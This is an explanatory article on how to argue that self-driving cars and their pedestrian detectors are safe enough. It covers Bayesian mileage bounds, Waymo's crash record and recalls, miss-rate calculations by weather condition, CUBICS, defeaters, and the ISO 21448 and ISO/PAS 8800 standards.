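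*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from assessors. In Zhao and colleagues' version, assessors state their confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. They also state a minimum rate, since a tyre can fail however good the software is. The method then uses the prior distribution least favourable to the safety claim among all those that fit these statements.

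Let p be the death rate that the manufacturer wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the least favourable case puts the probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. A vehicle that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The odds that the vehicle meets the limit are then approximately

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it:

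| Evidence before the road test | Odds at the start | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (θ = 90%) | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| Weak (θ = 10%) | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| Not used (zero-failure bound) | – | 275 million |

Strong prior knowledge reduces the driving required by three-quarters. That knowledge could come from simulation, the track record of similar systems, or verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car. But being 90% sure at the outset that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a strong assumption. If the main doubt is whether the car detects pedestrians, the manufacturer needs evidence about perception to justify that figure, and therefore needs labels again.

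A single death also greatly increases the mileage the method requires. For a stricter limit of one death per 243 million miles, the formula with θ = 90% requires about 186 million miles with no deaths and 3.9 billion with one. This is because the least favourable assumption after a death is that a vehicle meeting the goal would be almost perfect, which makes the death strong evidence that this vehicle does not meet it.

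### Why a falling intervention rate is not enough

Drivers take over from test vehicles far more often than those vehicles crash, so a manufacturer can soon plot a trend in these interventions. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of intervention data from Waymo to forecast interventions. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe.

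Intervention counts depend partly on the driver. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and some dangerous errors pass unnoticed because nothing happens to be in the way. Drivers may also become less alert as the system improves. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors per 100,000 miles in each of two years. The driver catches nine in the first year but only five in the second, having come to trust the car. Interventions have fallen by 44%, but uncaught errors have risen from one to five.

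The other reason is that a downward trend over many software versions does not guarantee that the latest version is an improvement. If an update makes the car much worse, the forecast will still predict improvement until failures start to occur. Zhao and colleagues add that rewarding a low intervention rate encourages companies to lower the rate instead of improving safety.

### A driverless fleet with fewer crashes than human drivers

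Waymo's robotaxis provide the best case for relying on outcomes because they have no driver on board to hide their errors. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

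| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The human figure for injury crashes includes a correction for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

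An independent study had similar results. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. But only one of the 64 involved a pedestrian and three involved a cyclist. For cyclists, the data are consistent with anything from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many.

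Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic braking. But Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

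These results support a strong argument against requiring a separate figure for perception. ISO 21448 starts from tolerable harm and works down to a limit on the detector's errors, and each step requires another uncertain probability. Counting injuries measures harm directly, without assuming that camera and lidar err independently or that confidence remains calibrated at dusk. If the vehicle injures far fewer people than human drivers do, the rest of the system is evidently making up for whatever its detector misses.

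The argument is convincing for injury crashes on the streets where these cars have driven, but weaker for deaths. Although the fleet's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the zero-failure calculation, that calculation assumes no deaths and one unchanging system, while Waymo's total combines miles from many software releases. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes.

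### Rare conditions

An average over 271 million miles can hide poor performance in conditions the cars seldom encounter. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little or no snow. In Infobae's report, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that aggregate dashboards can become publicity that plays down such edge cases.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix on six occasions in April 2026 and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

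Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that by November, after further incidents, California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways and the company had stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A crash count would therefore have given no warning, even if it had included freeways.

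The same article describes a different failure that did end in a collision. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view. Such a crash raises the collision count by one, but it is weak evidence of how often the cars lose track of a temporarily hidden person.

### Software updates

A software update can introduce a fault into a fleet with an excellent record. Waymo's August 20, 2025 release changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were blocking it, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), engineers traced the cause in October after noticing that cars were passing stopped buses at a higher rate.

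That rate worked as a safety performance indicator should, revealing the fault within weeks of the release's broad deployment in mid-September and before any collision. It could not identify the cause, because a car that failed to see the stop arm would also have driven past the bus. Engineers had to investigate to learn that the fault was in prediction.

Waymo finished installing a correction on November 17, 2025. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, is examining further incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations came after it (*The Straits Times' US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

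Serious crashes would reveal a bad update much more slowly. Suppose a new release raised their rate tenfold, from about one per 90 million miles to one per 9 million. Over its first 10 million miles, the release would add about one serious crash to the record, and the pooled reduction would fall only from 95% to 93%.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much driving a new version needs after the old one has completed its 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs none if assessors are certain that it is no worse than the old one, about 19 million miles if they are 99% sure, and about 170 million if they are 80% sure. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the old version's miles cannot remove the 20% doubt that the new version is worse.

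Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough through its safety case, and uses its crash record only afterwards, to check that process. Tests of the perception component can help with the earlier decision, since engineers can run a new detector on stored, labelled recordings before any customer's car uses it. In *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2020) derive a reliability requirement for each sensor, as they did in earlier work on redundant sensors, and describe how to check it with field tests, proving grounds and simulation.

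## Combining the measurements in one safety argument

A limit on a detector's errors helps a safety case only if someone can show that a detector within the limit makes the car acceptably safe. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe in *The missing link* that published safety cases tend to leave this step out. For example, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) contains sample claims that an automated vehicle crashes at most 89 times per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The templates do not show how the detection rate relates to the crash rate.

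### From crashes to missed frames

Salay and colleagues' own template starts from the kinds of crash that a perception error could cause. For each kind, it multiplies three quantities:

crash rate = rate of the dangerous situation × P(dangerous run of errors in it) × P(crash after such a run).

The detector mainly affects the middle quantity, which the template divides by conditions that make perception harder, such as weather or crowding:

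P(dangerous run of errors) = Σ (share of condition × rate in it).

The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover every case. A separate term covers crashes of kinds that nobody listed.

Salay and colleagues tried this on a lidar detector, using KITTI data and considering one kind of crash, in which the car runs into a stopped car ahead. The tracking software drops the stopped car after nine missed frames in a row. They showed through physical analysis and simulation that, in the worst case, a crash follows if the approaching car then fails to brake for five more frames, or about half a second. A dangerous run therefore contains at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 frames during the approach.

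| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes (upper bound) | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Labelled frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on dangerous runs, per 100,000 approaches | 1.15 | 206 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.1 | 8.9 |

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total because only 67 labelled crowded frames were available for testing. The detector actually missed a smaller share of frames in these scenes than in the others. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the total would be about a ninth as large. The total is useful here mainly for choosing which frames to label next.

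The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If that happened with one stopped car in 1,000, there would be at least 100 dangerous runs per 100,000 approaches, ten times the calculated bound.

### Clear weather, rain and fog

Here is the same kind of sum for a pedestrian detector, with invented figures. The team has labelled data from clear weather and rain but none from fog, so the only upper bound it can give for the miss rate in fog is 1, the highest possible value.

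| Condition | Share of driving | Bound on the miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Fog | 1% | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0118 |

Fog accounts for about 85% of the total. The detector may do well in fog, but the team has no evidence to justify a lower figure.

The shares also need evidence. Salay and colleagues suggest weather bureaus as a source, but the shares should be of pedestrian encounters, which may differ from shares of driving time. If 2% of encounters happened in fog, with correspondingly fewer in clear weather, the total would rise to 0.0218.

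The team could deal with the fog in three ways:

| Change | Contribution of fog | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude fog from the operational design domain | 0 | 0.0018 |
| Label 299 independent fog encounters and find no misses | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |
| Add a fog alarm that fails in at most 5% of fog | 0.0005 | 0.0023 |

Excluding fog works only if the car stays out of it. If the car still drives through a tenth of the fog, the total is 0.0028.

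Labelling has a large effect early on. Just 30 independent fog encounters without a miss bring the bound for fog below 0.1 and the total to about 0.0028. Labelling far more than 299 encounters achieves little, because clear weather and rain still contribute 0.0018. But if the detector turns out to miss 40% of pedestrians in fog, the total cannot fall below 0.0058 without a better detector or one of the other two changes.

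The alarm's figure assumes that the car stops safely whenever the alarm sounds, and that the detector misses every pedestrian whenever the alarm doesn't sound. To show that the alarm fails in at most 5% of fog episodes, the team needs at least 59 independent episodes in which the alarm sounded early enough. A visibility meter can confirm the fog, so nobody has to label pedestrians.

The 5% can be multiplied by the detector's own miss rate in fog only if that rate is no higher in the fog that the alarm fails to notice. If the detector missed 20% of pedestrians in fog, multiplying would reduce fog's contribution from 0.0005 to 0.0001. But fog that leaves the image looking normal could make both the alarm and the detector fail, as glare may have done in Tesla's cars. False alarms matter too. If the alarm also sounded in 1% of clear and rainy driving, about half of all alarms would be false.

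### CUBICS and opinions with uncertainty

The bounds in the table stay fixed until somebody recalculates them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) describe in *CUBICS* a way to update such figures continuously from field data, for example from a detector in shadow mode. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "foggy, dawn or dusk", and keep a separate *opinion* about the detector for each one. An opinion consists of belief that the detector works, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

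belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The expected success rate is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the *base rate*. The base rate is the success rate the team assumes before it has any data, normally one half.

A car may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to rain, one missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog count and 0.2 to the rain count.

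Herd and colleagues tested the method on a camera detector, YOLOv12, and BDD100K, a large public dataset of driving images with tags for weather and time of day. These are the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
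| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which the pooled figure does not show. If the 22 people were independent cases, so few detections would be very unlikely at a true detection rate of 65% in those conditions. But several of them may have been in the same image, and the uncertainty value does not account for that.

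Herd and colleagues also combine the situations into one overall opinion. It has the same expected success rate as the pooled figure and 21 times the uncertainty, which is still only 0.0017. An engineer who looked only at the overall opinion would hardly notice the problem in fog, so the separate opinions are the useful ones.

An expected rate also cannot replace a bound. With no fog data, CUBICS would put the expected miss rate in fog at 0.5, and the total in the pedestrian example would fall from 0.0118 to 0.0068. If the team chose an optimistic base rate of 0.9, the total would be 0.0028. In both cases, the team would have observed no pedestrians in fog. CUBICS does report an uncertainty of 1 when there is no data, and a safety case that uses the expected rate should report that number beside it.

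### Where do the successes and failures come from?

In the experiment, human-made labels determined whether the detector had found each person. A car in the field has no such labels, and CUBICS does not supply them. Its formulas need a count of successes and failures as input.

Suppose a fleet meets 200 pedestrians in fog and its detector finds 50 of them. The manufacturer learns of only 15 of the 150 misses, perhaps because the driver braked in those cases. It enters 50 successes and 15 failures into CUBICS, which returns an expected success rate of 76%, although the true rate is 25%. With ten times as much driving, the expected rate would still be about 77%, but the uncertainty would fall from 0.03 to 0.003 because it measures the amount of evidence, not its accuracy.

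An assessor could check the detector against a second sensor or machine labels, but both may miss the same pedestrians in fog that the detector misses. It is safest to have people label a random sample of fog recordings.

Wrong weather tags distort the counts too. If 22 clear-weather cases, 14 of them detected, were mistakenly tagged as fog, the expected success rate in fog would rise from 25% to 43%. Herd and colleagues found that such errors matter most where data are scarce. They also note that the method never discounts old observations, so its estimates can understate the uncertainty if the detector's performance changes.

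### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a stated reason why a step in an argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the detector missed 3 of 20 dummies in fog. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the claim without showing that it is false.

Suppose the team has no labelled fog data and tries to argue from other measurements that the detector misses few pedestrians in fog. Each measurement has at least one undercutting defeater:

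| Measurement in fog | Defeater | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar nearly always agree | Fog hides the same pedestrians from both | Human labels for a random sample of frames in which both report an empty road |
| The detector's average confidence is high | Missed pedestrians have no confidence value | A count of misses in staged fog tests |
| Boxes rarely flicker | A pedestrian missed in every frame causes no flicker | Tests with dummies at known positions |
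| Engineers have listed and tested the triggering conditions | The list omits a worse combination, such as fog and oncoming headlights | A search for failures with unlisted causes, which can reduce the doubt but not remove it |
| Machine labels show few misses | The labelling model used the same foggy images | Human labels, or a sensor close to the pedestrians |
| The cars have hit nobody | They drove little in fog, or slowed down anyway | A record of pedestrian encounters and speeds in fog |

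Most of these refutations require knowing where the pedestrians were, so they still need labels, although a modest sample may be enough.

Under Assurance 2.0, a method described in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim counts as unsupported until the team has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Until then, every claim above it also counts as unsupported, up to the claim that the whole system is safe. Accepting a doubt is easier than refuting it, so the team should record its reasons for doing so. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down the rationale for every defeater, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact, especially when the team dismisses the defeater.

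### Why two measurements may count as one

Camera–lidar agreement and a lack of flicker are not fully independent evidence, because both checks rely on a missed pedestrian appearing in the other sensor's output or in another frame. If fog hides her from both sensors for the whole encounter, both checks pass.

For example, suppose the team initially thinks the detector is equally likely to be good or bad in fog. A good detector always passes both checks, while a bad one has a 30% chance of passing each.

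After the agreement check alone, the probability that the detector is good is 1 / (1 + 0.3), or 77%. If a bad detector passed the two checks independently, it would pass both with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the probability that the detector is good would rise to 92%. But if a bad detector passes the flicker check in exactly the cases in which it passes the agreement check, its chance of passing both is still 0.3, and the probability that the detector is good stays at 77%. More checks that a bad detector passes in those same cases would not raise it either.

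A staged test with dummies in artificial fog does not share that blind spot, because the testers know where the dummies are. If a bad detector had a 30% chance of passing this test, whatever its result on the other two checks, a pass would raise the probability to 92%. The staged test has different weaknesses, such as fog that differs from natural fog. A team should therefore compare the lists of defeaters and choose a next measurement that does not share defeaters with its existing measurements.

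### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 requires the residual risk of a driving function to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle, and requires developers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions. Its example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment, and Patel and Jung point out that it does not specify what holds in another. A team therefore cannot use the example to extend its clear-weather figure to fog.

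The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), deals specifically with AI and describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk. Hawkins (2025) lists its requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, and one of them covers the fog case almost exactly. If an AI system meets its safety requirements only "for a limited part of the input space", its developers must identify this, report it to the team developing the larger system, and document known weaknesses and the inputs for which they occur. In the example, the detector's developers would report that they have evidence for clear weather and rain but none for fog, and the vehicle's engineers could then exclude fog or add the alarm.

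Hawkins derives a requirement for a stop-sign detector from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The detector must detect signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Read literally, a detector could meet this requirement and still miss one sign in twenty in all of that sign's frames. The requirement also needs a figure for whole signs, for the same reason that Salay and colleagues' calculation fails for unusual cars.

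*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error limits for the AI component. According to the framework, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions but can ask a person to take over. Salay and colleagues' template is an attempt at that translation.

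Both documents are under revision. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO's project record. ISO/PAS 8800 is to become a series of full international standards. On October 7, 2026, ISO registered projects for Part 1, on definitions and concepts, and Part 2, on general requirements. Later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Until the new editions appear, the published versions are still the 2022 text of ISO 21448 and the 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800.

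### Should the argument be numerical?

The pedestrian example shows why numbers are useful. The sum shows that fog accounts for most of what the team cannot rule out, which a purely verbal argument might miss by describing fog as "rare". Salay and colleagues want every step above the test results to be a deduction, so that anyone can trace how a change in one miss rate affects the crash rate. Herd and colleagues consider complete statistical evidence for a whole vehicle infeasible, and instead use numbers for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest.

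The case against is that a calculation can be correct and still leave out the premise that matters. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) give an example in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*. Their software enlarges every box that a pedestrian detector produces, making it 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. They wanted to show that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian, and began with two premises:

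1. In the training data, the enlarged box always covers the label.
2. The detector behaves in its operational design domain as it does on the training data.

The conclusion did not follow when they translated this argument into formal logic, even though it looks convincing. The argument also needs the premise that the label covers the actual pedestrian. Once they added this premise and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C then A covers C, a theorem prover could confirm the conclusion.

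If both original premises had 100% confidence, a common method of combining evidence would have given the conclusion 100% confidence too. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a figure is only an upper bound unless the links between the premises and the conclusion are logically sound. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

Even if the logic is sound, the premises may be false. Cheng and colleagues call their second premise "extremely strong", and no real detector is likely to satisfy it. Their method can, however, expose missing premises. Applied to the sum over weather conditions, it would require the team to state that clear weather, rain and fog cover everything the car will meet. That premise would be false, because the list omits snow and any condition nobody has thought of. Suppose such conditions made up another 0.1%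 of driving, a figure that would itself be a guess. With no evidence about them, they could add as much as 0.001 to the total, which is more than clear weather contributes.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the argument separates the miss rate from the confidence in it, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) does. The miss rate can be a number because somebody counted misses. There is no comparable count for doubts about whether the list of conditions is complete or the labels are right, and the method usually handles these doubts qualitatively. For the pedestrian detector, the team could claim a miss rate of at most 0.0019 after labelling the fog data, and describe alongside it the defeaters it has refuted and the ones it has accepted.
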